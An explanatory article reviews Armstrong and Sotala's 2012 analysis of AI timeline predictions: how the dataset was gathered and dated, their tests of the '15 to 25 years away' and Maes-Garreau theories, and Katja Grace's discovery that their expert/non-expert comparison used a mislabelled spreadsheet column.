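# Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study of AI timeline predictions

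## What the study asked and why its authors expected experts to do badly

People have predicted when human-level AI, a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's, will arrive since the first years of computing. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that by 2000 a machine would pass for human in conversation about 30 percent of the time. Others have predicted human-level AI within a decade, within a century, or never. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) asked whether anyone's predictions deserve trust, and concluded that no group's did. The experts contradicted one another, and experts and non-experts alike tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, with both authors' agreement, that the study's best-known finding, that experts' dates look like everyone else's, rests on a spreadsheet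 error.

### Origin and publication

Stuart Armstrong was a research fellow at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with a background in mathematics and computational biochemistry. Kaj Sotala worked for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered 257 predictions about AI from the literature, 95 of which gave or implied a date, and Sotala categorised them. Armstrong writes in *AI timeline prediction data* that Luke Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute commissioned and paid for this dataset.

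Armstrong first published the results in a post on the forum Less Wrong, *AI timeline predictions*, on 17 August 2012, and released the data five days later. He then presented them at the Singularity Summit, a conference, in a talk with the same title as the paper, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). The paper was out by mid-November in the proceedings of the Beyond AI conference, which the University of West Bohemia published in Pilsen. Springer reprinted it as *How we're predicting AI* (2015) in the volume *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*.

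At the Summit, a listener asked whether more uncertainty meant that human-level AI would come later than people thought. Armstrong replied that the uncertainty should grow in both directions, since someone might have a crucial insight the next day. His own 80 percent range was 5 to 100 years.

Armstrong and Sotala returned to the subject with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in a journal article, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), which restates the 2012 results and adds five case studies. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, was wildly optimistic, although its writers had the best credentials available. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, attacked the field in 1965 and got a good deal right, including the trouble that ambiguous language would give computers, though he pushed his claims too far. Nine volunteers checked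 the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2009, and 42 percent of their assessments were true or weakly true. One review that Kurzweil commissioned gave a score of 102 out of 108. The remaining cases were John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about whether a program can understand language, and Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems of almost any design would seek resources and protect themselves. Armstrong and his coauthors concluded that experts are overconfident and that explicit models do better than bare judgement. Five cases are too few to establish either point, but Dartmouth and Dreyfus together give one clear instance in which the people with better credentials judged worse.

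### Types of prediction and ways of reaching them

Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as anything that constrains what we expect of the future. The definition is broad enough to include an argument that computers cannot think because they have no bodies, which is partly why so few of the 257 entries yield a date. They sorted predictions into four types. Timelines and outcome predictions are claims about when something will happen, such as Turing's. Scenarios are conditional claims, such as the economist Robin Hanson's 1994 argument that mass unemployment will follow if human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy. Plans are claims that a certain course of action would succeed, for instance that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan would produce an AI. They put everything else under "issues and metastatements", including the physicist David Deutsch's view that AI needs a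 fundamental advance in the theory of knowledge. In the 2012 study they tested only timeline predictions, meaning statements that give a date for human-level AI or that a reader can take as giving one.

The authors also distinguished six methods of arriving at a prediction:

- A causal model works forward from known facts and mechanisms, as physics does.
- A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. The standard example is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip.
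- The outside view places AI in a class of similar cases and assumes that it will behave like them. Kurzweil saw exponential growth all over computing and expected AI to follow the same curve.
- Philosophical arguments include outright impossibility claims, such as J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument from Gödel's theorem, and more modest attempts to identify problems that AI researchers will have to solve.
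- Expert authority asks the reader to trust the predictor's judgement where the stated reasons run out.
- Non-expert authority does the same for journalists, chief executives, or physicists speaking outside physics.

Most real predictions mix several of these methods. The labels describe how someone reached a prediction, not who made it. If an AI researcher offers a causal model, "expert authority" is the wrong label even though the researcher is an expert.

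### When experts judge well

Armstrong and Sotala took their theoretical argument from psychologists who had studied experts in many professions, so it does not depend on the dataset.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, set out to explain why two research traditions disagreed. Researchers on decision-making had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found flawed judgement. Cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in static subjects such as physics, and found real skill. Shanteau suggested that both findings were correct but incomplete, because competence depends partly on the task. Armstrong and Sotala reproduce the resulting list of task features:

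| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about what they are looking at |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is hard to predict |
| People accept that some errors will happen | People expect hardly any errors |
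| The same task comes up again and again | Each task is a one-off |
| They get feedback on their judgements | They get no feedback |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective impressions |
| The problem breaks into parts | The problem has to be taken whole |
| Tools that help with the decision are common | Such tools are rare |

Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters did well in the studies that Shanteau reviewed, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) treat such uneven skill as normal. An auditor, for example, may be very good with accounts receivable and much less good at spotting fraud. By the same reasoning, a researcher may be excellent at building AI systems but have no skill at predicting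 when a future system will be built.

When Armstrong and Sotala applied the table to timeline predictions, they found that only the field's willingness to expect and allow errors was clearly in the experts' favour. Nearly all the other features suggested that experts would do badly. Human-level AI would be a unique event, and experts disagree about it and rely mostly on untested impressions. Some features are hard to apply, since it is unclear whether a date for human-level AI is a judgement about a thing or about behaviour.

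Predictors have some control over their position in the table, because they can break the problem into parts, build a model and fit it to data, or make interim predictions and see how those turn out. Kurzweil and Hanson did some of this, but a surprisingly large number of experts did not. Some predictors based their dates only on their feelings, and the paper's examples of this include a 2007 prediction by Armstrong.

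In the Summit talk, Armstrong described missing feedback as "towering above all else" among the features, and research on intuition explains why. Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition requires surroundings regular enough to offer reliable cues, and enough opportunity to learn them. A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse has been through many fires. Weather forecasters, who can check a temperature forecast every day, do better with temperature and rain than with hail. Someone who predicted in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive in 1995 had never seen it happen, and would wait 25 years to find out whether the prediction was right, too late to improve many further predictions. Because nothing corrects the judgement along the way, *AI timeline predictions* inferred that biases should dominate it.

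The closest parallel in Kahneman and Klein's article is long-range political forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and reported in 2005 that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attributed this to the environment, because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. That is discouraging for predictions of when AI will arrive, but their article concerns intuitive judgement, meaning answers that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. A date derived from an explicit model is at least partly different. Armstrong and Sotala therefore had more confidence in experts who present a model, and cited evidence that simple formulas often outperform the experts who supplied the criteria for them.

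The table sorts tasks into those experts do better and worse at, but it doesn't quantify the difference, so readers can't use it to judge whether to expect errors of five years or fifty. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), the research project AI Impacts accepted that AI looks like a subject on which experts predict poorly, but noted that it had not investigated how accurate "poor" predictions are or whether AI belongs in that group. Armstrong had no figure either. When a member of the Summit audience asked about forecasts in other fields where the problem was eventually solved, which would have provided a basis for comparison, Armstrong answered that the comparison was a good idea but that no convenient database existed.

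AI Impacts also pointed out that experts predict some things very well, including the existence of the Higgs boson, the outcomes of chemical reactions and the movements of astronomical bodies. These examples come from sciences with well-tested theories and plenty of feedback, where experts should succeed according to the table, so they weaken the case against AI experts less than they might seem to. But they do rule out arguing that AI experts must be bad at prediction because experts in general are.

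Disagreement among experts is a better reason to doubt their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala reasoned that we listen to experts because training gives them insight, so if equally trained people reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions cannot have come from the training. AI Impacts agreed that when predictions are spread over a century or so, most of them must be wrong. But the whole distribution may still be informative, just as a crowd's guesses can centre near the truth even when most of them miss. The theoretical argument is therefore much stronger against relying on one expert's date than against using many dates together. AI Impacts guessed that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but "potentially fairly informative".

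Some readers of Less Wrong had another objection to the pessimism. One commented on Armstrong's short October 2012 post, *The difficulty in predicting AI, in three lines*, and argued that many bad predictions do not show that good ones are impossible. Armstrong replied that most predictions had no method, and that even those with better methods seemed to him barely better than guesswork. His first point describes past predictors, so only the second bears on what a careful forecaster could do. To support it, Armstrong needed a further argument about AI itself.

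### Grind and insight

That argument relies on a distinction used at the Future of Humanity Institute between goals that need only grind and goals that need insight. Grind means enough work and money applied for long enough, and insight means a new idea that no amount of routine work guarantees.

People are fairly good at estimating how long grind will take. Project managers can often judge how long a project will take if they are not directly involved in it, and release dates for video games are usually too optimistic but not absurd. In the talk, Armstrong gave the example of the next Michael Bay blockbuster, where one can make a reasonable guess from how long earlier films took and how far they overran. Moore's law is grind on a very large scale, with so many engineers contributing that their combined progress comes at a predictable rate.

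There is nothing comparable to count when progress depends on insight. The paper's example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom predicted when it would be proved. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026, and the proof passed a full computer check, as the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Armstrong and Sotala thought that the arrival of human-level AI might be harder to predict than such a proof, because mathematicians at least knew exactly what they wanted to prove, whereas nobody could list the insights that AI still lacked. The outlook would improve if any one of several insights could lead to AI, but they wanted good grounds before assuming so.

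In many timeline predictions, a calculation obscured this difficulty. Armstrong and Sotala called the pattern "Moore's law hence AI". The predictor picks a property of the human brain, such as its number of synapses or the operations it performs per second, works out when computers will match it, and predicts human-level AI for that year. Moore's law supports the second step, but not the assumption that a computer with enough power will think. If that needs an insight, the calculation only predicts when the hardware will be ready. Armstrong and colleagues add that the choice of threshold is also a matter of expert judgement.

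Armstrong told the Summit audience that even if an expert correctly predicted speech recognition, translation and route planning, the expert would still have to show that such modules combine into a human-level AI.

The distinction is a useful check on an argument, but it is less well supported than the table of task features. The 2014 article acknowledges that no existing publication used quite this concept, and that the difference is one of degree. It also doesn't settle which kind of problem AI is. The objection wouldn't apply to a forecaster who could show that grind alone would suffice. The authors thought that whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a brain and simulate it on a computer, came close to meeting this condition. Its proponents had divided the work into stages and explained why they needed no great new idea. Even so, when Armstrong's colleague Anders Sandberg simulated possible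 arrival dates under three scenarios, the results spread across the entire century.

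## Giving each prediction a date and testing two theories of timing

To check this expectation against real predictions, Armstrong and Sotala had to turn loosely worded statements into comparable numbers. They then tested two popular theories about the dates people choose. One is that people always predict human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away, and the other is that they predict it will arrive just before their own deaths.

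### Where the predictions came from

Wang and Potter searched the literature systematically, but few of the 95 dated entries named both a year and a probability. Armstrong wrote in *AI timeline predictions* that he had "construed" them as timelines. He told the Summit audience that he had not filtered the entries by how they defined AI. He kept anything close to human-level AI because splitting such a small set would have left too few entries in each group.

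Many of the entries came from a few overlapping circles. Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, sorted a cleaned version of the dataset with 65 entries. Five were predictions by the earliest AI scientists, all made before 1971. Eighteen came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s around mailing lists such as Extropy Chat. Another 23 came from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These three groups supplied 46 of the 65 entries, or about 70 percent, which leaves 19 others. (Muehlhauser printed 29, which does not fit the total.)

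Muehlhauser suspected that the searchers had found the predictions that were easiest for them to find. They worked for MIRI, which had created Less Wrong, where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. One of MIRI's founders had also been active on Extropy Chat. Searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found different predictions. The predictions are also unevenly spread over time. Muehlhauser counted only three individual predictions between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three were extrapolated from trends in computer power.

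A wider search would still have favoured people who chose to state their views. One reader of Armstrong's August post remarked that people are more likely to discuss AI timelines in public if they think them short. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect this. Near events are more worrying to people and more interesting to publishers, and people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. People also like to state beliefs they think others don't share, although this favours very long dates as well as very short ones.

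Further bias comes from what counts as a prediction. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original dataset included Kurzweil's yes but left out Kapor's no. It also contained several estimates of 70 years from a group whose members had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Only the first answer was counted as a prediction, so the wording of the question fixed the date almost regardless of what the group believed. Such bias can arise even when nobody makes a mistake. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect AI by then will mention it, and the rest may have no reason to.

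Sceptics who gave no date could be missing from the record entirely. Armstrong found no dated prediction from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away, and explained that early sceptics tended to call AI impossible.

AI Impacts estimated the size of the bias by comparing surveys with public statements from similar kinds of people. In four comparisons, the survey median was between 2 years earlier and 23 years later than the median statement. In three more, it fell within the range of the statements. The comparisons were rough and had few controls, but they suggest that the bias makes public statements earlier by about a decade or less, which is too little to explain why some predictions differ by a century.

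### Reducing each prediction to a single year

Armstrong went through the 95 entries and gave each an assigned date, the single year in which the predictor supposedly expected human-level AI. He followed these rules:

1. If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
2. If the predictor gave a year with a 50 percent likelihood, he took that year.
3. If the entry collected several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's prediction.
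4. If the predictor gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he took that date without correcting it.

He defended the last rule by saying that the list had roughly as many predictions of subhuman AI as of superhuman AI, and few of either. When the wording was ambiguous, he read extracts from the source and made a judgement call. Every assigned date was either a year the predictor had named or the midpoint of a range.

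The rules are easy to apply to some predictions, such as one the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1970. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human intellect, in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. The midpoint of that range, 1994, is the assigned date, and Rule 4 leaves it unchanged even though Good had more than human-level AI in mind. The horizon, the number of years between the prediction and its assigned date, is therefore 24 years.

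"Within 100 years" is much harder to date. If someone said it in 2000, the assigned date is 2100 if they meant a deadline, but 2050 if they meant a range from 2000 to 2100. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably do not mean dates 50 years apart. The choice also affects the test of the theory that predictions always place AI 15 to 25 years away, because "within forty years", read as a range, becomes a prediction of 20 years.

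The rule for collected opinions discards the most information. The AI researcher Donald Michie published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Little is known about how it was done, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* it is unclear whether Michie ran it. Armstrong posted *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* on Sotala's behalf in February 2013 with the 63 answers to the question of when computers would show adult human intelligence:

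| Years until human-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

The median is the 32nd answer, which falls in the fifty-year group. Under rule 3, all 63 opinions become one entry about fifty years ahead, which doesn't show that 26 people expected a longer wait.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted only eleven other pre-1980 predictions in the dataset, so the poll covered more than five times as many people as the rest of the early record. The dataset also seems to include the poll twice, once in an entry credited to the researchers Firschein and Coles. The median respondent in 1972 expected a longer wait than the thirty to forty years usual in later surveys, despite early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. Grace cautioned that the poll's options were coarse, and that some people who would have said 35 years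 may have rounded up to 50.

Sotala sorted the rest of the database into the same five categories, and Michie's respondents still looked clearly more pessimistic than people who had volunteered a prediction. AI Impacts objected that this compared a 1970s survey with statements mostly from recent decades. But the early public statements were, if anything, more optimistic than the later ones, so comparing predictions from the same period would have shown a larger gap, though with very few public statements to compare.

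Armstrong released a copy of the data without his assigned dates and encouraged others to decide on their criteria first, then date the predictions themselves. AI Impacts did something similar but recorded up to two years for each prediction: the earliest year by which the predictor called human-level AI likely, and the latest year by which the predictor called it unlikely. For example, "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only a latest unlikely year, 2080. This method includes Kapor's side of the bet as well as Kurzweil's.

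The researchers also cleaned the data by removing survey results, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart, and entries that did not seem to be about general AI or that had been collected in a biased way. They added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. These changes reduced the set from 95 entries to 65, which Muehlhauser later sorted.

| Version of the data | Median | Mean |
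|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's assigned dates, original data | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong's assigned dates, cleaned data | 2030 | 2046 |
| Latest year called unlikely, cleaned data | 2033 | 2067 |
| Earliest year called likely, cleaned data | 2037 | 2067 |

Cleaning the data did not change the median, and the new coding moved it by three to seven years. The median is therefore fairly stable, even though a single judgement can shift one prediction by half a century. The means are much less useful because a few extreme dates dominate them. Seven of the original predictions fell after 2100, including Armstrong's own from 2007, which put human-level AI in 2207.

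The new coding also has a weakness, because the earliest likely year is only an upper bound on when people expected AI. If an interviewer asks only about 2060, someone who privately expects AI by 2020 is recorded as calling it likely by 2060.

### Always 15 to 25 years away

An old joke is that AI always stays the same distance in the future. The cynical explanation is that predictors choose dates about twenty years away because this makes their work seem relevant, and they will have retired before anyone can show they were wrong.

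Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they labelled expert (34 percent) had a horizon of 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert (39 percent). They called the expert result weak evidence that experts prefer this range. The labels turned out to be wrong, but that does not affect the combined figure of 34 out of 95.

The evidence for the range of 15 to 25 years is weak partly because Armstrong and Sotala chose the range after seeing the data. In August, Armstrong started from the stereotype that predictions place AI 20 to 30 years away, found that it did not quite fit, and noted that 15 to 25 years would. By November, he and Sotala were testing that range as a theory. A range picked because it contains many predictions will look well supported by those same predictions.

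The paper also gives no figure for the share to expect without bias. There is no reason to expect horizons to be spread evenly. If they were spread evenly over the next 75 years, about 13 percent would fall in any given decade and 36 percent would look striking, but most distributions have a peak somewhere, and a peak at around twenty years could reflect what people sincerely believe. The peak also flattened when the data changed. In 2016 Grace published Armstrong's recount of the cleaned and recoded predictions, in which 36 percent lay 10 to 25 years ahead, so the same share was now spread over fifteen years instead of ten.

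A further difficulty is that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, and 23 of the 65 in the cleaned set come from Kruel's interviews in 2011 and 2012. If everyone who made a prediction between 2005 and 2012 had agreed on 2030, the median assigned date, their horizons would have ranged from 18 to 25 years. All of them would have counted towards the cluster, even though they had a particular year in mind and kept to it as it came closer.

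The two patterns can be told apart only over a long period. Horizons shrink by a year every year if people hold to a calendar date, and stay the same if they always predict AI a fixed number of years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its horizon, so there is no sign of shrinking, but it also warns that the data reveal little about long-run trends because so many of the predictions are recent. However, all six public predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned data had horizons below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about 1.6 percent of the time.

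One reader of Armstrong's August post redrew his chart with diagonal lines for calendar dates and thought that early predictors had favoured dates around 2000, while a later and larger group favoured the 2020s and 2030s. Another replied that clusters in so few points would probably not be reproducible. Both comments seem fair. If two generations had each settled on a round date a few decades away, the chart would look much the same as if predictors had always said "twenty years".

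Even a horizon that truly never changes can be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI has a steady 3 percent chance of arriving in any year, given that it has not arrived already. The chance that it has still not arrived after *n* years is 0.97 multiplied by itself *n* times. This falls to one half when

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(0.97) ≈ 22.8.

The forecaster's median is therefore about 23 years. If ten years pass without AI, the chance for the next year is still 3 percent, so the median is still about 23 years away. The forecaster would have said 2013 in 1990 and 2023 in 2000, and the two answers are consistent. Any steady chance between about 2.7 and 4.2 percent a year gives a median of 16 to 25 years. Radioactive decay follows the same pattern. An atom that has survived for a century is no more likely to decay in the next year than it was at the start.

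This defence covers only people who are openly very uncertain. A steady 3 percent chance each year means a 26 percent probability of AI within ten years and a 40 percent probability of waiting more than thirty. In 1962 Good guessed 1978, which was 16 years away, and in 1970 Good moved the date to 1994, which was 24 years away. That fits the pattern in the joke, but Good's 1970 margin of ten years either way was narrow. A steady 3 percent chance would have put only about 30 percent of the probability between 1984 and 2004. If Good was confident of that range, a steady chance does not justify the moving date. Most predictors gave no range, so it is unclear from their single dates whether they were reasoning in this way.

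The assumption of a steady 3 percent chance also needs defending. Decades without success should lower the chance and technical progress should raise it, so it would stay at 3 percent only if the two balanced. AI Impacts concluded that there was weak evidence that people tend to predict AI in about twenty years and little evidence that a bias caused this, which seems about right.

### Predicting AI just before one's own death

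According to the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that a technology will arrive just before they expect to die because they hope it will save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, formulated the law in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. On his site, The Technium, Kelly defined the "Maes-Garreau Point" as the latest date on which a prediction can come true within the predictor's lifetime.

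The original evidence is an anecdote that Kelly heard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*. Brooks said that Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to a computer, and had compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The two matched in every case, but nobody kept the data. Kelly then searched for predictions of the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which technology transforms human life beyond recognition, and found that half fell within the predictor's lifetime. But he assumed that everyone would live to 100, and expecting something within one's lifetime is a much weaker claim than expecting it just before one's death.

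Sotala made a proper test possible in August 2012. He assumed that each predictor would live to 80, or, for anyone already older, would die at their current age. He kept only each person's earliest prediction, so that a few prolific people would not dominate, and subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI. For someone born in 1950 who predicted AI for 2035, the result is +5, meaning five years too late. He posted 37 values, the lowest −41 and the highest +184. Grouped by distance from the predictor's expected death, they look like this:

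| Predicted arrival of AI | Predictions |
|---|---|
| More than 30 years before expected death | 3 |
| 11 to 30 years before | 6 |
| 6 to 10 years before | 6 |
| Within 5 years either way | 6 |
| 6 to 10 years after | 2 |
| 11 to 30 years after | 5 |
| More than 30 years after | 9 |

If the law held strictly, nearly all of these would be at zero or slightly below. Only six, or 16 percent, are within five years of zero (−5, 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3), and eighteen are at least twenty years from it. There is also hardly any sign that people tend to predict AI will arrive just before their expected death, since seven predictions fall in the ten years before it and five in the ten years after.

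The values cluster somewhat around zero, with fourteen within ten years of it, six between −31 and −11, and five between 11 and 31. But this could happen even if nobody was thinking about death. A 60-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years, as many people of all ages do, has a value of exactly zero. A reader suggested pairing the ages and predictions at random to see how many predictions would fall within a lifetime by chance. That would have been the right comparison, but Sotala only judged by eye that the values were fairly evenly distributed.

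The assumed lifespan affects the number of values near zero less than it affects Kelly's looser version of the law. Changing the lifespan from 80 to 75 or 85 would shift most values by five years, and the number near zero would go from six to roughly nine at 75 or seven at 85. The number of people who expected AI by the time of their death would rise from 18 of the 37 with a lifespan of 80 to about 27 with Kelly's 100.

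In the paper, Armstrong and Sotala used 55 predictions, of which 12, or 22 percent, had dates within five years of the predictor's expected death. They concluded that the evidence did not support the Maes-Garreau law. As with the 15-to-25-year range, they did not say what share to expect by chance, so the 22 percent figure alone is not enough to tell whether predictors mildly preferred such dates.

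AI Impacts used a test that avoids this problem. If people predicted AI for the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would give a horizon of about 50 years and a 60-year-old one of about 20, so age and horizon would have a strong negative correlation. In the cleaned data the correlation was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03 percent of the variation in horizons. A few very distant dates can hide a correlation in a dataset this small, and AI Impacts acknowledged that some other effect might be masking the law. Still, the near-zero correlation and the scatter in Sotala's values are together good evidence that people did not generally choose their dates out of fear of death.

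Maes may still have been right about uploading. AI Impacts pointed out that uploading might save a person from death fairly directly, while human-level AI would not obviously do so. Wishful thinking should be strongest where the predictor has most to gain. To look for wishful thinking about AI itself, AI Impacts suggested checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

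## Testing whether experts know more, and where the analysis failed

Neither theory of timing addresses whether AI experts know more than other people about when AI will arrive. To find out, Armstrong and Sotala looked at how much experts disagreed, compared experts' horizons with those of non-experts, and compared failed predictions with the rest. They took all the results as signs that expertise added nothing. The experts did disagree, but this is weaker evidence than Armstrong and Sotala thought. The comparison with non-experts used the wrong column of a spreadsheet, and the comparison of failed predictions with the rest has a selection bias.

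### Disagreement among experts

The dates assigned to different experts' predictions were often fifty years apart, which Armstrong and Sotala called strong evidence that experts were not providing good predictions. Two years later, Armstrong and colleagues left out dates after 2100 and found a standard deviation of 26 years, with no sign that the predictions were converging. They said the dates seemed "little better than random guesses".

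A spread of that size sets a minimum on how wrong individuals must be, even though nobody knows the true date. For any set of predictions of a single event,

average squared error = (standard deviation)² + (average prediction − true date)².

The last term cannot be negative, so the typical error (the square root of the left-hand side) is at least 26 years, no matter when human-level AI arrives.

But the last term could also be small. If the 88 predictors with dates up to 2100 had made independent errors with no shared bias, their average would typically have missed by only 26/√88, or about three years. Real predictors read the same books and make the same assumptions, so their errors would not cancel as completely. The spread does not measure the size of their shared error, which is what matters to anyone who wants to combine the predictions.

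Some of the spread in predicted dates has causes other than disagreement. The predictions were made over six decades, so two people who said "twenty years", one in 1970 and the other in 2010, gave dates forty years apart. People also had different events in mind. AI Impacts cites two AI researchers who answered questions about human-level AI. Pei Wang took it to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a human, though not necessarily with the same abilities. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do around 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people. Even two people who agree on the event may give different dates if one names the year when AI becomes more likely than not and the other the year when it becomes almost certain.

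### The mislabelled column

Armstrong and Sotala counted people with expertise in a relevant field, such as AI research or software development, as experts, and journalists, writers and amateurs as non-experts. They found the two groups' charts of horizons "almost identical", and suspected that both groups used similar psychological procedures to arrive at their dates. In the August post, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong had noticed only that the amateurs' predictions lacked a small rise at 50 years and more often went beyond 75. The 2014 article gave standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

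Katja Grace of AI Impacts discovered that the public spreadsheet did not divide people into experts and non-experts. When a reader asked how Grace had found the error, Grace could not remember exactly, but had used the data for many other purposes and had probably looked for the expert column to repeat the comparison on the cleaned data. AI Impacts was already warning in June 2015 that errors in the analysis put the finding in doubt. Grace waited to publish the explanation, hoping to find time to redo the analysis, and published it on 17 May 2016.

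The spreadsheet had eight labels for how a person had reached a prediction, including "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated this as a label for experts. No other label was a plausible candidate, and 62 entries had it while 33 did not, exactly matching the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. Sotala agreed that this must have been what happened.

The label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons beyond their intuition and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. The other 33 entries therefore included experts who gave models or arguments, non-experts who did not refer to experts, restatements, and unclear cases. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each had entries on both sides of the comparison, and together their entries made up a little over a tenth of the data.

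Grace noticed other names in the wrong group. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were not labelled experts, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach were. Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Darrach's reliance on Minsky would explain the label, though it does not make Darrach an expert. The prediction may not even have been Minsky's view, since, as Muehlhauser reports, Minsky later called the quotation "made up".

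Grace counted only about ten obviously dubious entries out of 95, though another thirty were dubious for other reasons. The "expert" label was therefore related to real expertise, but too loosely for readers to learn much about experts from the result.

The mistake was easy to make because Sotala had categorised the predictions and Armstrong had written the first analysis. Sotala wrote in June 2016 that he had coded the data one way and that a communication error had led to a misunderstanding about what the data meant. He was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that they had published the data, which let Grace catch it.

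Armstrong and Sotala unintentionally compared predictions that rested only on expert authority with all the others, and found little difference. This might suggest that giving reasons does not change the predicted date, which would count against their view that predictors with explicit models deserve more trust. Grace doubted that the result meant much, because several people had relied on expert authority about half the time and so appeared in both groups. Kurzweil's date, for example, hardly depends on whether he mentions computer hardware. The similarity is therefore weak evidence either way.

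Some readers concluded that the error invalidated the whole case against experts. Sotala replied that it did not affect the evidence from the experts' disagreement, the many past predictions that had proved false, or the psychological research on expertise. He is right that none of these depends on the mislabelled column, but all three have their own weaknesses, and the past failures are harder to interpret than they look.

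In *Academic Papers*, the publication list on his website, Sotala warns that one of the 2012 paper's conclusions is flawed and links to Grace's explanation. The 2014 article repeats that conclusion but has no such warning. The copy of the 2012 paper on Open Philanthropy's website still has the finding in its abstract, with no correction.

### Regrouping the predictors

No published reanalysis appears to have labeled the original 95 entries by expertise and repeated the comparison. The nearest substitute comes from AI Impacts, which divided the cleaned data into four groups by people's apparent research areas and activities. "AGI researchers" work specifically on artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI. Armstrong calculated new percentages for these groups, and Grace published them with the correction. The table shows these percentages with the median dates from AI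 Impacts, which use the earliest year by which each person called human-level AI likely.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 | 16 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 | 6 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 | 6 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 | 41 |

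The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI to arrive 18 years earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI did, and "others" expected it later still. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers grows from about five years among the most optimistic members of each group to at least sixty among the least optimistic.

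But the groups are very small. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and his percentages, which appear to include predictions from before 2000, are consistent with group sizes of 13, 22, 15 and 8. If those sizes are right, the 50 percent of "others" with horizons beyond 75 years are four people. Timing could also explain some of the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, since AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier. Among predictions made before 2000, the median was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists, at least partly because the AI researchers made theirs much earlier.

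Judging by the same group sizes, Armstrong and Sotala might have reached much the same conclusion with the right labels. If both kinds of AI researcher count as experts and everyone else as non-experts, 13 of 35 experts (37 percent) and 8 of 23 non-experts (35 percent) gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The two figures are again nearly equal, but only because each side combines an optimistic group with a more pessimistic one, so Armstrong and Sotala might still have missed the larger differences within each side.

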